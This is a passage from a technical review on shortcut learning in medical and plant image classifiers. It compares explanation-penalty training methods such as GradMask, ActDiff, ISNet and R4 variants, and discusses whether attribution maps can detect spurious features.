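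The worst-group figures for the skin lesions do not show a drawback. The three groups are benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with a patch, and cancerous lesions, which never have a patch.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancerous | Average of the two groups without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
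| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Gradient search and penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Accuracy on cancerous lesions fell by about 16 points with the gradient penalty and 17 with CDEP. The ordinary network probably got some cancers right through the shortcut, because it treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. The last column, calculated from the group figures, suggests that neither penalty made the network better at telling benign from cancerous lesions without patches. Even the best combination gained only about two points on this measure, less than the variation between runs. The penalties mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, and moving the ordinary network's decision threshold might have had much the same effect. Worst-group accuracy also treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad, although in a clinic the missed cancer is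 usually worse.

Heo and colleagues tested whether a network still used the patch by filling it with the image's mean colour. On benign images that had contained a patch, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for gradient search, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for interval bounds with the penalty. The filled region may itself be an unusual input, but the 17-point fall still suggests that the second model partly relied on the patch.

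The leaf test is easier for these methods than images from a new farm would be. Heo and colleagues had no images from outside the laboratory, so they took test images from the same collection and set the background to one constant value. As they acknowledge, any method that makes the network rely less on the background can do well on such a test. The leaves, camera and lighting still match the training data. When they added strong noise to the backgrounds instead, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for ordinary training, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for gradient search with the penalty. The methods ranked in the same order as with a constant background, but the best accuracy was far below the 76.7% that the same method reached there.

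### Penalising the steepest gradient nearby

Two of the same researchers later merged the two ideas into a single penalty. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it where the gradient is largest within reach of the training example:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\varepsilon}\big\| m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\|_2.$$

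In the staircase example, the gradient is 0 at $x_2 = 0$ but 2 at $x_2 = 0.5$, so a neighbourhood of radius 0.5 is large enough to include the nonzero gradient. If the gradient with respect to the marked features stays below $\delta^*$ throughout the neighbourhood, moving those features by up to $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta^*\varepsilon$.

Finding the true maximum is intractable for complex networks, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 takes the worst of several random samples, Adv-R4 searches using gradients, and Cert-R4 computes an upper limit from interval bounds.

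| Worst-group accuracy | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Choosing the best variant for each dataset makes the advance look larger than it is. Rand-R4 is best on skin lesions but worse than the older combination on leaves, where Rand-R4's score has a standard deviation of 29 points. Cert-R4 beats the older combination on both datasets, but by only 0.6 points on skin lesions. The older combination scored 65.2% and 80.1% in Heo and colleagues' experiments, so the same method's result can differ by 4 to 6 points when it is repeated.

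Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks deliberately. Enlarging them did the most harm, because the penalty then covered parts of the image that the model needed. Shrinking them had little effect. Cert-R4 kept its accuracy on decoy digits as the researchers removed masks, until none were left. They advise putting effort into a few accurate masks before collecting many.

In a further experiment relevant to Theorem 1, the older methods' accuracy on decoy digits hardly changed with the share of images that had masks, but it dropped quickly when the researchers moved weight decay away from its tuned value. They suspect that much of the success credited to explanation penalties came from weight decay smoothing the network. Friedrich and colleagues' test suggests that weight decay does not explain all of it, since the gradient penalty helped far less with arbitrary masks than with correct ones.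 Still, a comparison with ordinary training should give both models equally well-tuned weight decay.

Cert-R4 reached its result on the digits without weight decay, but it is sensitive to the network's design. Its accuracy fell rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, and interval bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks.

### Adversarial training without a mask of the shortcut

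All of these methods need someone, or some program, to mark the shortcut. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do without that. Their loss has four parts:

- the usual classification loss;
- a penalty if a tiny, deliberately harmful change to the image alters the prediction or the Grad-CAM map;
- a penalty for differences between the Grad-CAM map and a guide image;
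- a term that asks for correct predictions and consistent maps on blends of two images of the same class, and favours sparse maps.

The guide is a greyscale copy of the input. Chen and colleagues reason that it brings out object boundaries and contrast. But brightness doesn't indicate which parts of an image are stable features. For a photo of a dark dog on a pale floor, the guide would steer the map towards the floor.

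Their theory has the same structure as the staircase. If two images show the same object and their backgrounds differ by Δ, then

$$\|f(x_{\text{test}}) - f(x_{\text{train}})\| \le \|\nabla_{\text{bg}} f(x_{\text{train}})\|\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{\kappa_\Phi}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}}$ is the gradient for the background pixels and $\kappa_\Phi$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. Setting the first term to zero leaves the second, which grows with the square of the distance. Chen and colleagues argue that their training reduces both terms. For the first, that depends on the guide pointing away from the background.

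On LabelMe, one of the four VLCS photograph collections, the method's accuracy under attack was 55.7%, compared with 4.2% for ordinary training. Most of this gain comes from the adversarial part of the method, since removing the guide did not change accuracy under attack on LabelMe.

Gains under distribution shift were smaller. Chen and colleagues trained on each VLCS collection and tested on the other three. Their method beat ordinary training on 11 of the 12 train-test pairs and raised the average accuracy from 61.5% to 65.9%. An older method that penalises the gradients of all pixels equally, with no guide, averaged 63.6%, so general smoothing could account for nearly half of the gain. They also report the best average rank among six methods, but that ranking needs checking because, for two of the competitors, three accuracies are identical to the second decimal when the training and test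 collections are swapped, which looks like a copying error.

Better guides did improve accuracy. For models trained on the Caltech101 collection, average accuracy on the other three collections was 41.3% with greyscale guides and 47.5% with guides made by people. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guides lowered the average to 38.4%.

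## Chest X-rays from different hospitals and viewing angles

The coloured patches and the agar each occupy a known part of the image, so a person can mark them. Differences between hospitals are harder to mark. A letter near the shoulder may reveal where a chest X-ray was taken, but hospitals can also differ in exposure, contrast and patient position, which affect the whole image. When a model trained at one hospital fails at another, researchers often find that its attribution maps highlight the shoulders and take this as evidence of a shortcut.

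Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from the assumption that misplaced relevance is a sign of poor generalisation, and came to doubt it. They trained networks to use the anatomy that a doctor would use, then separately measured accuracy under distribution shift and how well the saliency maps agreed with masks of the relevant anatomy. If the assumption is right, both should improve together.

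### Reversing the link between disease and hospital

In the hospital experiment, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training set, 90% of the diseased patients came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. These proportions were reversed in the validation and test sets. Each set had equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients and equal numbers from each hospital, so the healthy patients had the opposite split. There were 5,542 training images, and 2,770 each for validation and testing.

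The viewing-angle experiment used a public collection of pneumonia images, with 2,696 for training and 1,348 each for validation and testing. The X-ray beam can enter through the patient's back or chest, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this choice as a well-documented source of shift. In the training set, 90% of the diseased patients had one view, and in the test set 90% had the other. For both experiments, Viviano and colleagues also built a version with no link between the disease and the hospital or view.

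The reported metric is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the model usually scores the healthy patient higher. A model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on the training data and 0.10 on the test data.

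They also made a synthetic dataset in which the network has to tell whether an image contains one cross or two. A small box in a bottom corner indicates the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in testing.

### Five ways of using a mask

The masks for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas, and the mask for an enlarged heart was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The simplest method, masked training, shuffles the pixels outside the mask in the training images but leaves the test images unaltered.

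ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, shows the network both versions of each image and penalises any difference between its activations:

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\big\|_2, \qquad x_{\text{masked}} = x\odot m + \text{shuffle}(x)\odot(1-m).$$

Here $L_{\text{clf}}$ is the usual classification loss, $o$ is the activations near the end of the network, and $m$ is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside. An adversarial version replaces the distance with a second network that predicts from the activations whether the image was masked. The classifier learns to produce activations that don't reveal this.

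GradMask comes from Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*. It penalises gradients outside the relevant region:

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{\partial\,|\hat{y}_1-\hat{y}_0|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\Big\|_2,$$

where $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_0$ are the scores for diseased and healthy. The fifth method, the gradient penalty from the decoy digits, differs only in which gradient it uses. That gradient shrinks to zero as the model becomes undecided, whereas the one in GradMask does not depend on how confident the model is.

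Simpson and colleagues proposed GradMask partly to deal with features specific to one hospital, but they tested it on small datasets with no shift between hospitals. With 64 or 128 training images, AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.027 on scans of the liver, pancreas and heart, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours.

### Measuring the overlap

To compare a map with a mask of $n$ pixels, Viviano and colleagues took the map's $n$ highest-ranked pixels. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets share $k$ pixels,

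$$\text{IoU} = \frac{k}{2n-k}.$$

An IoU of 0.40 therefore means that about 57% of the top-ranked pixels lie inside the mask, and 0.62 means about 77%.

Larger masks produce higher scores by chance. A random ranking scores about 0.33 if the mask covers half the image but only 0.05 if it covers a tenth, so scores for the large circle and the small pneumonia boxes are not comparable. In colonoscopy images, *endoExplain* (2026) found that five attribution methods had average IoUs between 0.101 and 0.195 on one external collection, while guessing the centre of the image scored 0.182.

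### Accuracy and maps under the two shifts

All figures are averages over ten training runs, and the overlaps in these tables use input gradients.

| Hospital experiment | AUC with shift | Overlap with shift | AUC without shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
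| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

Under the hospital shift, ActDiff and GradMask improved both accuracy and maps. Masked training had the highest AUC, but its maps did not clearly improve, and its average maps showed even more relevance on the shoulders than the maps from ordinary training did. No method came close to the AUC of 0.93 that ordinary training reached without the shift.

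| Viewing-angle experiment | AUC with shift | Overlap with shift | AUC without shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, not far from that of a model that recognises only the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its overlap fell with all three attribution methods tested (input gradients, integrated gradients and covering parts of the image). GradMask had the best overlap by input gradient, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

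Several methods also lowered performance when there was no shift. ActDiff's score fell by 0.30 in the hospital experiment and by 0.16 in the viewing-angle experiment, where masked training fell to chance. When Viviano and colleagues allowed a much weaker penalty for ActDiff, its score recovered fully in the hospital experiment but reached only 0.61 in the viewing-angle experiment.

On the synthetic images, accuracy and overlap were strongly related. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0, and most methods that moved relevance away from the box generalised much better. Viviano and colleagues found no such relation in the X-rays, and they now doubt that attribution maps can diagnose overfitting.

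### How far the settings explain the weak link

Across the six methods in each table, the rank correlation between AUC and overlap is about 0.4 for the hospital shift and −0.5 for the viewing-angle shift, but six methods are too few for a firm conclusion. If masked training were excluded, because its AUC varied a lot between runs, the hospital correlation would be 0.8.

ActDiff's result in the viewing-angle experiment is the most striking, but it may have little to do with the penalty. When the researchers searched a wider range of settings, the best penalty weight was about $10^{-12}$, and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. A weight that small can hardly have changed the training, although the researchers suspect that even a tiny weight has a strong effect in this experiment because the masks are small. Other settings are a likelier cause. The learning rate was 0.000017, compared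 with 0.01 for ordinary training, and the researchers picked the best epoch using validation images with the reversed shift. A network that learns slowly may go through a stage where it does not yet depend on the view. If so, we would have no reason to expect its maps to improve.

The gradient penalty had the smallest weight the search allowed, 0.0001, in both experiments with a distribution shift, so its low scores are weak evidence about how a stronger penalty would perform. In a separate run with a weight of 1, it still did no better than ordinary training.

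GradMask is a cleaner comparison because its learning rate was almost the same as that of ordinary training. Its AUC and its overlap, measured by input gradient, both rose under both shifts. The best remaining counterexample is masked training in the hospital experiment, which also had a similar learning rate. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask can also respond to similar shapes outside it. Relevance would then appear outside the mask even though the network never had a chance to learn the shortcut there.

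All these results also depended on validation images in which the shift was already reversed. When Viviano and colleagues gave the validation set the same 90% link as the training set and fixed every penalty weight at 1, the hospital results partly held up, with an AUC of 0.78 for masked training, 0.74 for GradMask, 0.69 for ActDiff and 0.64 for ordinary training. In the viewing-angle experiment, every method scored below 0.5, and ActDiff (0.33) did worse than ordinary training (0.37). The researchers therefore recommend taking validation images from a different environment, and note that nobody needs to know exactly how it differs.

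### Shortcuts without a location

Masks cannot remove a shortcut that also lies inside them. The average X-rays in the viewing-angle experiment show strong differences between diseased and healthy patients in the lungs, shoulders and torso, so the viewing angle also affects how the lungs look, which is where pneumonia appears. The circle in the hospital experiment also contains much more than the heart.

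Suppose that one hospital's images are slightly brighter everywhere. A network can detect this by averaging the brightness inside the mask. Its gradient outside the mask is then zero, so GradMask imposes no penalty, and its saliency map overlaps the mask perfectly. Another network could average the brightness of the whole image. ActDiff would not penalise this network, because shuffling pixels doesn't change their average, but its saliency map would cover the image evenly. Both networks use the same shortcut and would fail in the same way, even though the first network's map matches the mask much better.

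*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that masking images tightly to the lungs consistently reduced accuracy, probably because the area around the lungs contains useful context. Looser masks reduced it less.

Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, avoid marking regions in the training images. They define medical concepts, such as a type of lesion, as directions in the network's activations. To find a direction, they paste patches that contain the lesion onto healthy images, paste healthy patches onto others, and compare the activations. Training then penalises activations that point away from the concept directions:

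$$D = 1 - \cos\big(a, \Pi(a)\big),$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $\Pi(a)$ is its projection onto the space that the concept directions span. If $a = (3, 4)$ and the only concept lies along the first axis, the projection is $(3, 0)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4.

In one test by Corbetta and colleagues, no mask could separate the shortcut from the object. The network must detect squares, and in training the squares always have diagonal stripes. The method significantly improved accuracy on squares without stripes, and they also report better results on retinal images from a different distribution. The method still requires someone to name the relevant concepts and outline them in a small set of images. A concept direction can also pick up other features that tend to occur with the concept, so they build the example images carefully.

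### Tests at hospitals outside the training data

Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and their shifts large. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 28,673 training images on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of nine diseases. They compared a network trained only on image labels with one trained to find the boxes, and tested both on collections from other hospitals without reversing anything.

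For fractures, the network trained on labels had an AUC of 0.93 at its own hospital, but 0.51 and 0.55 on the two external collections. The network trained on boxes reached 0.67 and 0.78 on those collections. It also located most abnormalities better. On external images of collapsed lungs, its localisation score was 0.55, compared with 0.04 for the network trained on labels. Accuracy and localisation therefore improved together, but the boxes may not be the only cause, since the second network also had a different architecture and received larger images. Its diagnosis is also the score of its highest-scoring box, so its accuracy and localisation are linked by design.

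The strongest evidence for penalising relevance outside a mask comes from Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. Their method, ISNet, computes LRP maps during training and penalises relevance outside the lungs. They trained it on datasets in which different diagnoses came from different sources, a common practice that encourages a network to recognise the source. They then tested it on images from other hospitals.

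| Training | COVID-19, average F1 | Tuberculosis, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.550 | 0.728 |
| Cutting out the lungs first | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.809 |

In the maps Bassi and colleagues published, ISNet also has the least relevance outside the lungs. A mask suits these datasets better than it suits the viewing-angle experiment, because some of the shortcuts are letters and markings near the neck and shoulders. The link between source and diagnosis was also absent at the new hospitals rather than reversed.

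Masked training improved accuracy in Viviano and colleagues' hospital experiment but lowered performance in Bassi and colleagues' study. When Bassi and colleagues trained a network on X-rays with everything but the lungs erased and tested it on whole X-rays, average F1 on COVID-19 fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Viviano and colleagues filled the area outside the mask with shuffled pixels, which may teach a network to ignore clutter, while training only on erased backgrounds gives it no chance to learn this.

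### Better maps without better models

Several recent studies evaluate both explanation maps and accuracy, but most do not test on X-rays from a different hospital. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) guided four chest X-ray networks towards annotated regions. Its score for alignment between maps and annotations rose by 0.343 to 0.499, while classification changed only slightly and improved in three networks. *Learning To Focus* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains in accuracy and map quality across eight medical datasets. *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) uses "generalization gap" to mean the difference between validation and test scores, which does not measure performance at another hospital.

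Higher overlap doesn't guarantee a more faithful map. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped. The share of relevance inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%, and accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.9%. On three tests that remove or restore parts of the image in order of relevance, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94% even though the most relevant pixel fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier work had shown that a model can identify the tumour type in this dataset without seeing the tumour.

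*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared two types of explanation map for the same classifiers. One type matched radiologists' boxes better, at least under lenient criteria, but was less accurate about how the prediction changed when the researchers covered parts of the image. This was true of all three architectures and every training run.

Attribution maps may look more reliable on images with planted shortcuts than they are on real images. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that visually prominent features, such as artificial lesions inserted into medical images, can inflate the scores of attribution methods. This might partly explain why overlap and accuracy agreed so well on Viviano and colleagues' synthetic images.

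### Map quality and errors at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the link on individual predictions. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. They scored each saliency map by dividing the share of relevance inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so a map with evenly spread relevance scores 1.

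The convolutional network's median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong positive findings. The table gives the probability that a correct positive finding scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 means the score separates them no better than chance.

| Convolutional network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance inside the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
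| Model's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Adding the map score to a confidence-based error detector never improved detection by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made detection worse. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi they were associated with fewer errors. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of findings at the two sites, since within single findings the map score was nearly useless at both.

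The architecture helps explain why the maps added so little. For this network, the Grad-CAM map before negative values are set to zero satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW(z-b),$$

where $z$ is the class score, $b$ is a constant and $HW$ is the number of cells. The map spreads the evidence already in the score over the image. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest too.

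These natural shifts were also much milder than the constructed ones. On the findings the sites shared, the convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner. The decision thresholds transferred much worse. At Stanford, the share of fluid-filled lungs the network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although it still ranked patients with the condition above those without it fairly reliably, with an AUC of 0.83. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample, which requires labels from the new hospital but no attribution maps.

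## Shortcuts that nobody has named in advance

Someone has to suspect a shortcut, such as coloured patches or hospital markings, before they can penalise a model for using it. Sometimes people first suspect a shortcut because of the explanation maps, as with the agar under the beet leaves. If nobody knows what to look for, they have to rely on the maps to find it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal such shortcuts.

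### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

The researchers trained models on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They planted a shortcut in the training images of a single class, using either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

To check that a model relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to test images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class, they counted it as defective. To count as normal, a model had to reassign less than 10% of the images for every class and all three shortcuts.

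They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For an image with the shortcut, the ideal map of a defective model highlights only the shortcut. If a normal model's map resembles that ideal, it raises a false alarm. For images without the shortcut, the researchers compared the two models' maps with each other. If these maps look alike, someone who has only such images will notice nothing wrong.

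| Similarity of maps, hand X-rays | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: defective model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal model and ideal map (false alarm) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: defective and normal model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: defective model and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

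SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also, to a fair degree, when the model did not. For dog breeds, the input gradients of the normal model were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of the defective one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. The methods may highlight the tag because it is visually prominent, given the warning in *Feature salience*.

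Blur was much harder to detect. A tag has sharp edges and a definite position, while blur removes detail across the whole background, so no particular pixel stands out. The size of the difference is less certain than the table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues list similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 in an appendix table for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, and do not explain the discrepancy.

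They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag when the image lacks one. Their results clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar. Maps from two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, but the table does not include that comparison.

Two other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing the shortcut. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both without false alarms, but it struggled with blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the defective model looked normal. A variant that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of images. Influence functions,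 which rank training images by how much they affect a prediction, helped only if the user started from an image containing the shortcut.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

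| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the defective model without a warning, and only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected it with one. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the defective and normal models the same, while people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the defective one a point lower. Their median rating of 3 means they were hesitant, but they still would not know which features to mask.

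### Traces that people miss

The maps may contain more information than people can see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each shortcut, they used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell the two kinds apart using maps from the other 60 models. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

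It was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. For images from the shortcut's class that did not contain the shortcut, accuracy was 84%, 90% and 86% respectively. So even a diffuse shortcut left traces in the maps of images without it, where Adebayo and colleagues had expected a user to find nothing. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure. In their test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known stripe, while a perfect map scored 1.000.

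However, the classifier was trained on 70 models with the exact shortcut it had to detect. The result shows that the information needed to detect that shortcut is present, but someone facing an unknown shortcut has no such set of models to train on.

Medical images provide more favourable evidence, at least for some methods. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 20% to 100% of the diseased cases. The test images had the same shortcut in the same proportion, so accuracy looked excellent and could not reveal that the classifiers relied on the shortcut. They measured how many of the shortcut's pixels were among the top 10% in each explanation map.

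SHAP did extremely well on the tag but struggled with the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and predicts from those maps, had the most balanced results. Gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the shortcut, which fits its high false-alarm scores on the hand X-rays. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify such faults. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither method, which partly explains the disagreement. But Sun and colleagues scored only images in which adding the shortcut flipped the prediction, and they knew which pixels to count. They had no human readers, and they call a study with human readers the ultimate test.

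Recent tests are similarly encouraging when the shortcut is local. In an exercise from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier trained on images with a marker in one corner is 98% accurate with the marker and 63% accurate without it. The Grad-CAM map always peaks in that corner on marked images, and it still does so on 92% of clean images, compared with 56% for an ordinary saliency map. A model trained without the marker rarely produces such a peak. A user could therefore notice that the map highlights an empty corner, but according to the textbook this works "only if you know to check".

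*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a way to detect shortcuts without naming them in advance. For classifiers that take an image and a text, it measures how much a prediction depends on each and flags unusual values. At its stricter threshold, it caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. Each group had only 10 or 15 candidate inputs. The method also needs a set of shortcut-free inputs to define what is usual, so a shortcut present in nearly all the available data would look normal.

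Rare shortcuts cause the opposite difficulty. If a shortcut occurs in 2% of images and someone inspects 50 saliency maps at random, there is a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) that none of those images contains it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up relevance over labelled segments, such as sky or road, across a whole dataset. The resulting tables revealed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images. However, the tables have rows for segments, so they would not list a blur that runs across every segment as a separate item.

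### Two models with the same map

Inspecting maps more carefully, or inspecting more of them, would not solve every case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some maps leave out the information the user wants. The theorem covers methods that are complete (the relevances add up to the total change in output) and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's relevance comes from its own function.

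For any moderately flexible class of models, a user who has only the explanation map may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near a given input. For example, the user may be unable to tell whether the model's output would change if a suspected shortcut changed.

Two small models show how this happens. Both have two inputs, and $x_2$ is the suspected shortcut:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + |x_2 - 1|, \qquad g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1.$$

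For the input (2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and SHAP give both models the same relevance map, (1, 0). In $f$, the first part rises from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ has relevance 1. The second part falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1, so $x_2$ has relevance 0. Yet raising $x_2$ from 2 to 3 increases $f$ by 1 and leaves $g$ unchanged.

In general, let $\Phi(f,x)$ be the map, $\mathcal{F}_0$ the models that ignore the shortcut near $x$, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models that depend on it there. A decision rule $h$ takes a map and gives the probability of declaring that the model depends on the shortcut. Its worst-case rates of correct answers are

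$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f,x)),$$

and the theorem states that

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1.$$

Guessing "dependent" at random with probability $p$ gives rates of $1-p$ and $p$, which sum to 1. If two models in opposite groups share a map $\varphi$, the first rate is at most $1 - h(\varphi)$ and the second is at most $h(\varphi)$, so they sum to at most 1.

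Such pairs exist whenever the class contains functions that can bend between the baseline and the input, because the bends can produce any total without changing the function's behaviour near the input. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and $f$ needs only three ReLU units. The proof fails for linear models, where a feature's weight is its relevance divided by its distance from the baseline.

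The theorem concerns the worst case, so an explanation can still reveal a shortcut in a particular trained network, as SHAP did with hospital tags. SHAP covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. For a small tag, this comes close to testing whether removing the tag matters, rather than how the model responds to slight changes. Input gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they describe only the effect of very small changes, as the staircase function showed.

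Correlated features also limit attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups avoids this. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another, because the order of such a pair is arbitrary. They checked the result by computer and recommend averaging SHAP values over several models. A tag that appears on nearly every diseased patient and nobody else is nearly collinear with the signs of the disease.

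### Changing the input and watching the output

For $f$ and $g$, one extra evaluation is enough to show whether changing $x_2$ changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach. Once the user has defined the question precisely, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform more complex attribution methods. An attribution map compresses the model's behaviour between baseline and input into one number per feature, whereas a query directly measures the behaviour the user wants to know about. If random changes to a feature alter the prediction just 1% of the time, 500 queries have only a 0.7% chance of missing the effect.

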